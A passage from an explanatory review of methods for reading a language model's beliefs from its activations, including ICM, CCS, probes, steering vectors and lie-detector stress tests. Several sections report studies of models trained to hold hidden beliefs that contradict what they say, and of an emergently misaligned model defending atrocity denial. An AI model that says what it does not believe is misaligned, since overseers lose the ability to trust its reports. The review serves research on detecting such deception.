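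ICM also has some information about the sign, which CCS lacks. Its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meaning the model has learned from ordinary text, so a completely reversed set should be harder to predict than a correct one. In a check that supports this inference, Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, and accuracy on a set of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

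### How well ICM works

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and measured accuracy on new examples. They also trained CCS probes, reporting the best layer and the better of the two signs. The figures are percentages:

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
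| Is this answer true? (common misconceptions) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not tested |

The reference labels are correct answers except in the third row, where each is a single person's judgement. ICM nearly matches training on correct labels and beats CCS by 10 to 28 points.

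Two of the results also count against particular rivals. The second task, from the TruthfulQA benchmark, uses questions that many people answer wrongly, so labels that followed popular opinion should have done badly. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM cannot have been reproducing human guesses. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's training data included it. The benchmark's correct answers are also those that a well-informed person would give, so the result can't show whether the labels reflect the model's own belief or its estimate of what such a person would say.

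Wen and colleagues designed one task that they expected ICM to fail. The hypothetical user preferred poems that mention the sun, but they prompted the model only to choose the better of two poems. ICM did no better than chance. The model had no information about the user's preference, and a coherent set of labels based on another idea of a good poem would have scored well under ICM's objective.

The mistakes in ICM's labels are not random. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors worked much less well as examples. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. This is encouraging for anyone looking for the model's belief, but it also means the errors fit in with the other labels, so checking for coherence is unlikely to expose them.

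Removing logical consistency lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on the task of comparing replies, the search then nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most, much as the confidence loss does in CCS.

### Coherence as a short description

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, calculated one answer at a time with the earlier answers in the prompt. ICM's score is very similar, but it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

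An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to describe, so the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description. In one of their examples, a person chooses a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. Choosing mayonnaise for both has a probability of 0.3 (1.74 bits), while choosing mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries has a probability of 0.175 (2.51 bits). Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent answer, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise for burgers (0.35 against 0.3) and ketchup is more popular for fries.

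The probabilities come from the pretrained model, so the missing supervision comes from the text it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole process semi-supervised. Their theorem concerns methods that fit some labelled examples while preferring short descriptions. Among these methods, those whose probabilities are closest to the process that generated the right answers have the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They assume that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process. They also caution that the method with the best bound may not perform best in practice.

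The guarantee depends on the number of labelled examples, N. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers differs from its accuracy on the labelled examples by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where L is the length of the description in bits. For a 20-bit description and δ = 0.05, this is 48 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and 15 points with 1,000. With no labelled examples there is no bound at all. Qiu and colleagues have a separate argument for optimising coherence alone, but they present it as a conjecture with a heuristic justification.

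Description length ranks the 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers, which negation alone cannot distinguish, and usually puts a single set first. That set is the one the pretrained model can predict most easily, which may or may not be the true one.

Suppose a model can predict each of 1,000 answers with probability 0.99 if they follow popular opinion, but only 0.97 if they follow the truth, because some of the facts are obscure. Encoding the answers then takes 14.5 bits under popular opinion and 43.9 under the truth. Stating which of the two the answers follow adds only about a bit to each, so popular opinion gives the shorter total and is chosen. With 10,000 similar questions, the gap grows from about 29 bits to about 294. More statements would therefore make the wrong choice more secure, just as more reviews did with Alice. If the truth were easier for the model to predict, as it may have been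 on TruthfulQA, more statements would strengthen the right choice.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments show that coherence can track honesty, at least on a small scale. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when each was scored separately. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. The deceptive solutions were not designed to agree with one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether honest solutions would still score higher than a consistent set of lies.

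In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly replaced a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, using its other answers as context. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, although picking the best round afterwards inflates that figure. In preliminary runs, some answers had collapsed into a narrow pattern. The researchers think the search had found answers that were highly coherent but often wrong, and they limited the problem by drawing half of each new sample from the original prompt.

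### Agreement, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such methods still find truth under less convenient conditions. They replaced ICM with bootstrapped labelling, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found about as accurate. The model labels the examples, then labels them again with some of those labels in its prompt, and repeats this for several rounds. They also tested CCS, principal components, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and combinations of these.

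In one set of experiments, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers gave one of the two, picked at random, an extra feature. The prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with it, or the solution had extra punctuation, or it was in a different tense:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
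| Extra punctuation | changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most likely of the three to displace truth because it is the most salient. They also tried Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation on the version with the professor, but it made no appreciable difference.

A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a method has found the wrong feature. It may still be following the truth, but less reliably. Since the professor was right half the time, one could tell these cases apart by looking separately at the problems where the professor was right and those where the professor was wrong. The table gives two invented cases with the same overall accuracy:

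| What happened | Professor right | Professor wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method became less reliable | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The method partly follows the professor | 95% | 45% | 70% |

Only the second problem is a failure of identification, because it would remain even with a better estimate of the same direction. A better estimate might fix the first problem.

### Truth against political leaning

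An experiment with political statements gives more direct evidence, because each statement had separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels better. Those methods had found a different feature from the one the prompt asked about, not just a noisier version of it.

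Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped labelling matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. But bootstrapped labelling had failed on the political statements.

### Unbalanced training sets

A researcher looking for rare misbehaviour will probably have a training set in which nearly every example is harmless. On the mathematics problems, CCS and principal components both did worse after training on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, but about as well or better after training on only incorrect ones.

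Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, since subtracting the "yes" and "no" means should remove truth in both cases. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that wrong solutions vary in how obvious their errors are. If subtle errors score −1 along the truth direction and glaring ones −3, subtracting their mean of −2 leaves 1 and −1, so the scores still differ along that direction. If correct solutions all score 2, subtracting their mean leaves no difference among them. The researchers chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC on labelled test data, so the good result shows that the probes found a useful direction, but not that the probes could identify which end was true.

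Results were worse on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 on the smaller one.

Imbalance was only one cause. In a post about the experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that performance was already low with a balanced set, partly because of salient features such as answer length. The data also contain a rival feature that could raise the scores. According to the paper, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe that detected the weaker model's commands would appear somewhat able to detect malice.

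### Questions without an answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods recognise questions with no factual answer by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political claims in between.

The measure is half the variance of the mathematics scores divided by the variance of an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. If correct and incorrect solutions score 2 and −2 and every political claim scores 0, the result is 100%. If the political claims also score 2 or −2, it is 50%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every method that used no labels for these questions was below 60% on this measure.

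The failures had different causes. CCS had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which is a failure of identification. Bootstrapped labelling ranked the mathematics solutions well but was overconfident about the political claims, and Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the liberal answers correct. Those labels could reflect the answers the model would give if forced to choose, but a method that can only label claims "true" or "false" cannot show whether the model treats the question as factual.

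### Voting among probes

A single probe might find the wrong feature, so one could train many and combine them. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. In one version, they use each probe in turn to label the training set. If its labels differ from those of the ensemble so far on at least half the examples, they reverse the probe before adding it. In another version, they weight each probe by its performance on easy labelled questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions counts about twenty times as much as one with 0.6.

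Majority voting reduces errors well when they are independent. If 101 probes are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If most of the probes track political leaning, voting will make the ensemble track it more reliably. Choosing the probes is therefore a decision about the domain, much like a psychologist's choice of tests.

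The experiments gave mixed results. On the political statements, ensembles of principal components matched factual correctness better than political leaning, while every other method did the opposite. On the news comments, the same kind of ensemble still matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness when the prompt was about explicitness.

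## What evidence could show that a feature is the model's own belief?

More data and stricter coherence requirements can both make a feature other than truth look better, so neither is enough to show that a feature is the model's own belief. A probe that scores well on labelled statements shows only that the activations carry information about truth. To call the feature a belief is also to claim that the model relies on it to decide what to write. That claim needs separate evidence, because two features may match on every statement even if the model uses only one of them.

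### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a belief-like representation. A feature can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The feature is right about settled facts that the model should know | Many other properties coincide with truth on settled facts |
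| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, paraphrases get the same one, and compound sentences fit their parts | What most people believe can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the feature works for every subject | Some experiments find different directions even for closely related statements |
| Use | The model relies on the feature to work out what to write | Nobody knows in general how a model combines its beliefs with everything else |

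Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy as the standard over reasonableness because reasonableness is much harder to test, and because only true beliefs would help explain why language models succeed at so many tasks. The standard may seem too strict, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but they apply it only to questions on which the model ought to be right. A linguist learning an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

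Uniformity resembles measurement invariance, but it is partly a convenience. If a model represented truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them. A failure of uniformity is therefore stronger evidence against the probe than against the model having beliefs.

CCS optimises a part of coherence, and its evaluations measure accuracy. Neither bears on use.

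### Whose belief would it be?

Some researchers doubt that a language model has beliefs of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the model as a simulator that plays characters. On this view, it is wrong to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot, although a character it plays can appear to have them. The helpful assistant that answers most users would be one of these characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) concedes that, on factual questions, there is "little to distinguish role play from authenticity". This seems right, because playing a reliable expert for long requires getting the facts right.

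Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. Whether a given model tracks the truth is an empirical question, and they accept that it may not.

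Their reply answers the objection about prediction better than the one about characters. A simulator might track what is true only to predict what a well-informed character would say, just as it might track a flat-earther's opinions to predict what the flat-earther would say. Its estimate of what is true would have a special status if the model could be shown to use it whatever character it plays. For instance, a model writing as a flat-earther might start from its own estimate that the Earth is round and reverse it, or it might retrieve the flat-earther's opinion directly, without using that estimate.

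*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the more practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. The paper warns that this approach works less well for language models than for people or animals, because a model's beliefs change easily with context and models tend to treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

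### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the practical view with what amounts to a one-factor model. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each of nine models sixteen prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to act under a rule to act if the probability is above 20%, or whether to take a bet that wins four points or loses one. Someone maximising expected points would take that bet whenever the probability of winning is above 20%, so the two decisions are equivalent.

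They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers, and that the answers were independent once z was known. In their model, the probability of choosing an action a follows

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(z) is log[z/(1 − z)] and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers put pairs of cases in the right order on the other answers about 80% to 95% of the time. Letting z have two dimensions brought no detectable improvement. A model's stated probability was also a good measure of z. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance, above chance, that all the other answers gave together.

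This is good evidence that one variable accounts for much of what these models do in these tasks, but it does not show that the variable is the model's own view. The stated probabilities and the decisions would follow z just as closely if z were the model's estimate of what a competent doctor would conclude.

The variable also changes from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case several times, and sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case. Part of the belief therefore depends on the reasoning in a particular run, and a probe that reads the activations before that reasoning would miss it.

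### Why the informed person is hard to rule out

To check a probe's output on a question, researchers have to know the answer. If they know it, a well-informed person would give the same answer. So if a model is right about both the fact and what that person would say, its estimates of the two will agree.

| Statement | Model's own estimate | Its estimate of what an informed person would say | Can researchers check it? |
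|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | true | true | yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains. | false | false | yes |
| A drug works, according to studies that share an error only the model has noticed. | false | true | only once someone finds the error |

The second row separates the model's belief from ordinary opinion, so common misconceptions make useful test questions. Only the third row separates the model's belief from informed opinion. A researcher who labelled the statement in that row today would label it true, so a probe for the model's belief would be marked wrong and a probe for informed opinion would be marked right.

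Herrmann and Levinstein give several properties that coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. They also list claims that researchers would like to ask a model about but cannot put in a test set, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "most people won't benefit from multivitamins."

A researcher could partly address this problem by recording a probe's outputs on open questions and checking them once the answers are known. If the probe was right where the experts of the day were wrong, it could not have been tracking those experts' opinion. But this test only works on questions where the model does better than the experts, and it can't rule out that the probe tracks what experts will eventually say.

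### How far a factor can agree with something outside the tests

Psychologists face the general form of this problem when they ask how a factor relates to a variable that was not among the tests. *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors* (Steiger, 1979) proves a theorem that gives the range of possible correlations between the factor and that variable.

Call the outside variable y and give it a variance of 1. The tests predict a share R² of that variance, just as they predict a share ρ² of the factor's. Both variables can then be split into a predicted part and a remainder:

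ξ = ξ̂ + u  and  y = ŷ + e

The remainders are uncorrelated with anything that the tests predict, so the correlation between the factor and y is

cov(ξ̂, ŷ) + cov(u, e)

The data determine the first term. They say nothing about the second, because the factor model only requires u to be uncorrelated with the tests and to have a variance of 1 − ρ². Since a covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, the second term can lie anywhere between

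−√((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²))  and  +√((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²))

In the earlier example with three tests, ρ² was 0.5. Let y be the coin flip used to build the factor scores, coded as 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The coin is unrelated to the tests, so R² is 0 and the correlation can be anything from −0.71 to +0.71. Set A, which added 0.71 for heads, correlates with the coin at +0.71, and set B, which subtracted 0.71 for heads, correlates at −0.71. For any other trait unrelated to the three tests, some set of factor scores also fits the tests perfectly and correlates with that trait at 0.71.

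The range narrows as the factor becomes more determinate. If nine wordings each load 0.5 on a shared belief, ρ² is 0.75 and the limits are ±0.5. If 4,096 independent coordinates each load 0.1, the limits are about ±0.15.

This freedom concerns the unobserved belief. A researcher can compute a probe's output and correlate it with any measured variable. But the theorem shows why outside evidence is needed. Even if a few wordings fit together well, the belief behind them may correlate either positively or negatively with an outside variable. Measuring that variable helps only if the researcher also knows from another source how the belief should relate to it. Someone who knew that the true factor correlates at +0.71 with the coin could reject set B. For a language model, the answers to easy questions can provide this evidence, since a capable model almost certainly believes that cats are mammals.

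### Labels as anchors

A few labelled questions can rule out many candidates. Suppose a researcher has 1,001 candidate features, one of which is the model's belief, and each of the other 1,000 agrees with the right answer only by chance. A wrong candidate matches twenty labels with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so on average about 0.001 wrong candidates remain. That number doubles if the researcher doesn't know which sign of each feature means "true", because a candidate can then match the labels with either sign.

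The labels here are anchors, meaning that they connect an already short list of candidates to something known. Training a probe on labels asks much more of them. The calculation also depends on the candidates being unrelated to the truth, which the most worrying rivals are not:

| How often a wrong candidate agrees with the labels | Average number left out of 1,000 after twenty questions |
|---|---|
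| 50% | 0.001 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 95% | 358 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A rival that agrees with the truth on 95% of questions would match the truth on all of ninety random questions about 1% of the time. A single question on which the two differ would rule it out, so it is more efficient to choose questions with particular rivals in mind. No number of labels can rule out a rival in the last row, and informed opinion is one of these rivals.

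The model must also be right about the anchors. If it gets one in ten such questions wrong, its belief will match all twenty labels only 12% of the time, and the researcher will probably discard it. Allowing up to four mismatches keeps the belief 96% of the time but also keeps about six wrong candidates. With fifty anchors and up to ten mismatches, the researcher would keep the belief 99% of the time and an average of only 0.01 wrong candidates.

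Finally, the list of candidates must be finite. CCS searches all directions in activation space, and with 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many fit any twenty labels. A researcher would need some other reason to consider only a few directions, such as the leading eigenvectors from Schouten and Bloem's method. If the model's belief is missing from that list, the anchors may pick out the candidate closest to it.

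### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure needs both convergent and discriminant evidence. For an anxiety questionnaire, convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of anxiety, such as clinicians' ratings. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with a questionnaire about something else, such as depression, even though the two questionnaires share a format. Without discriminant evidence, two measures of anxiety might agree only because both pick up general unhappiness.

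Convergent evidence for a truth probe could come from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder infer z from a model's answers alone, so if a probe's scores for the same patients correlated with z, two very different methods would agree. Discriminant evidence requires statements on which truth and a named rival property differ.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected evidence of the second kind. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says when it acts as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they kept only questions on which the assistant was right. They then had three models answer the same questions as one of fifteen characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The data contain 8,916 answers.

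In the simplest comparison, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters. Many earlier probes separated the two well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this by detecting the instruction to play a character instead of truth. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a rival:

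- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- Character's belief: the prompt introduces someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to express that belief.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the true answer breaks this rule while the false one follows it.

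The table gives AUROCs for several of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. All of them were trained with labels or with contrasting instructions.

| What the probe was trained on | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
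| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On the compliance test, all four earlier probes in the table usually ranked false answers above true ones. They seem to have learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in a model trained to be honest.

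To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so truth no longer coincided with compliance or likelihood in the training data. The probe's perfect scores in the last three columns are therefore unsurprising. Its result under the character prompts is better evidence, because it was not trained on characters.

Passing such tests rules out only the rival explanations that someone thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special datasets but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so there must be at least one more rival. Informed opinion also passes every test in the table, because all the questions have known answers. The study defines the default belief by what the assistant says, so its results cannot distinguish the model's belief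 from the opinions of the assistant as a character.

### Changing the activations

Testing whether a feature meets the standard of use requires an experiment on the model itself. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered its activations along a candidate truth direction. If this regularly changes the model's answer from "True" to "False", the model was probably using something along that direction.

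However, an answer can also change because the model was pushed towards a particular word, not because its belief changed. Suppose the model answers yes to "Is it true that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" and no to "Is it false that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" Making the model believe that the tower is elsewhere should reverse both answers, whereas pushing it towards "no" would change only the first. Experiments that always ask the question in the same form cannot distinguish these two causes.

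In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for several orthogonal directions that each control a model's answers about simple facts. They trained the directions so that adding them to the activations would make the model say "Yes" to false statements, and removing them would make it say "No" to true ones, without changing its responses to unrelated instructions. They then drew random mixtures of the directions and removed each mixture. With five orthogonal directions, this made 100% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers wrong, and 97.3% of Gemma-2-9B's. In the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figure fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27.1% with five.

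Because several directions can change the model's answers, success in changing answers cannot single out one direction as the belief. Having several such directions does not imply several beliefs, though. If the later layers add two numbers in the activation, raising either number has the same effect, although the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. The directions may also control the answer more than the estimate behind it, because the training target was the word "Yes" or "No".

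Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to an activation to change what a model writes. For small changes, the effect of adding v with strength α is approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the model's original output scores and J is a table of how strongly each number in the activation affects each score. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then v and v + w have the same effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers ignore the second. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then changes the output equally, though the cosine between them is only 0.20. A probe along (1, 5) would mostly read the number that the model ignores. A vector that steers well may therefore be a poor measure of what the model uses.

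The proof assumes that the later layers ignore some direction and that the linear approximation holds. A direction that has no effect for one prompt could have one for another. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors to a steering vector for truthfulness, and the average difference in the outputs was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This comparison is informative only if the original vector has a clear effect, because two vectors with very little effect would also look equivalent.

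The best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier example with unequal noise, the best probe had weights proportional to (9, 1), but imitating the effect of a true statement requires raising both coordinates equally, along (1, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.78.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that work best for probing also work best for steering, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a noise-adjusted probe to the difference between the mean activations of true and false answers. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could appear to steer better by disrupting the model more. In 59 of the 60 combinations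 of model, layer and concept that they checked for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. So a probe may be reading the right feature even if its direction steers weakly.

Even if changing a feature changes a model's answers, the feature may represent what an informed person would say rather than what the model believes. A model trained to give answers that people approve of might rely on such an estimate. A more revealing experiment would find both this estimate and the model's own estimate of what is true, change one at a time, and see which governs what the model does. To find both, a researcher needs questions on which they differ, but doesn't need to know which is right.

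### Models whose speech departs from the truth

Researchers can create some of these differences themselves. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that made errors when the prompt named Bob instead of Alice. A probe could still read the right answer when the prompt named Bob, which showed that a model can represent the truth while writing something false. But Alice's answers were always correct, so the truth, Alice's opinion and an informed person's opinion were all the same.

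Role-playing offers a more natural version of the same test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play fifteen characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements the character would have accepted with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also presented the false claims as things the model had said, then checked whether it defended them when challenged and whether it used them in later reasoning.

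For comparison, the study included Llama 3.3 70B after training that produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to behave badly in general. The probe score for that model covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
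|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller programme of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row looks like acting, because the model speaks as the character but the probe's score and the model's later reasoning change little. In the last row, both the probe's score and the behaviour change. The middle row is harder to interpret because, after the fuller character training, the model defended the character's errors at least as often as the misaligned model defended its own claims, but the probe's score moved less than half as far. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two methods fail to converge, and the experiment can't show which of them is wrong.

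Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something like coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Another reason for caution is that a probe von Klinski and colleagues trained on similar bare statements, using the same model, scored only 0.607 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. They point out that Sturgeon and colleagues placed statements in the user's message, while they used answers the models had written. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results for statements placed in the model's own turn, so the position of the text may not explain the disagreement.

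In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. They took the models' written reasoning as evidence of those beliefs and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The detectors were two probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the reasoning. Among ordinary models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the trained models, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that appear in the reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

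Training could also separate a model's own belief from its estimate of expert opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that whoever controls a model's training text could trick it into terrible beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which implanted beliefs behaved much like ordinary knowledge, except when they contradicted basic facts about the world. To test a probe this way, researchers would have to train the model on text that teaches it both that a claim is true and that experts deny it. If the text only repeated the claim, the model might also come to expect experts to accept it, and its belief and its estimate of expert opinion would change together.

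### Do hidden states know more than outputs?

CCS was first motivated by the hope that a model's activations might contain correct answers that its outputs do not. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a large gap of this kind in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used fifty labelled questions to calculate the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. They then scored each new answer by how far its activations lay along that direction, and compared the results with those from choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

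On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, choosing answers by the direction was correct 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for the probabilities. On two benchmarks of school and general knowledge, the direction was more accurate by up to 32 percentage points. The gap was smaller on the harder task of judging a single answer without alternatives, where the AUROC was 0.693 for the direction and 0.578 for the probabilities.

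The comparison favours the direction in two ways. First, only the direction used fifty labels, so it could partly reflect how correct answers in a benchmark tend to be phrased. Second, the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its truth, so a model may give a low probability to an awkwardly phrased answer that it would have endorsed if asked. The baseline did not use answers that the models wrote themselves.

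In two of the three models examined, the directions for the benchmarks on science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were also nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction worked on biology but not on misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several independent kinds of correctness, but a similar pattern would appear if each direction partly reflected the style of its benchmark.

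Even a real gap between activations and outputs would be weak evidence of belief. If the model doesn't use the information along the direction when it answers, that information fails the standard of use, however accurate it is. A probe may be combining clues that the model never combines. To count as an unexpressed belief, the information would have to affect something else the model does, such as its later reasoning or decisions.
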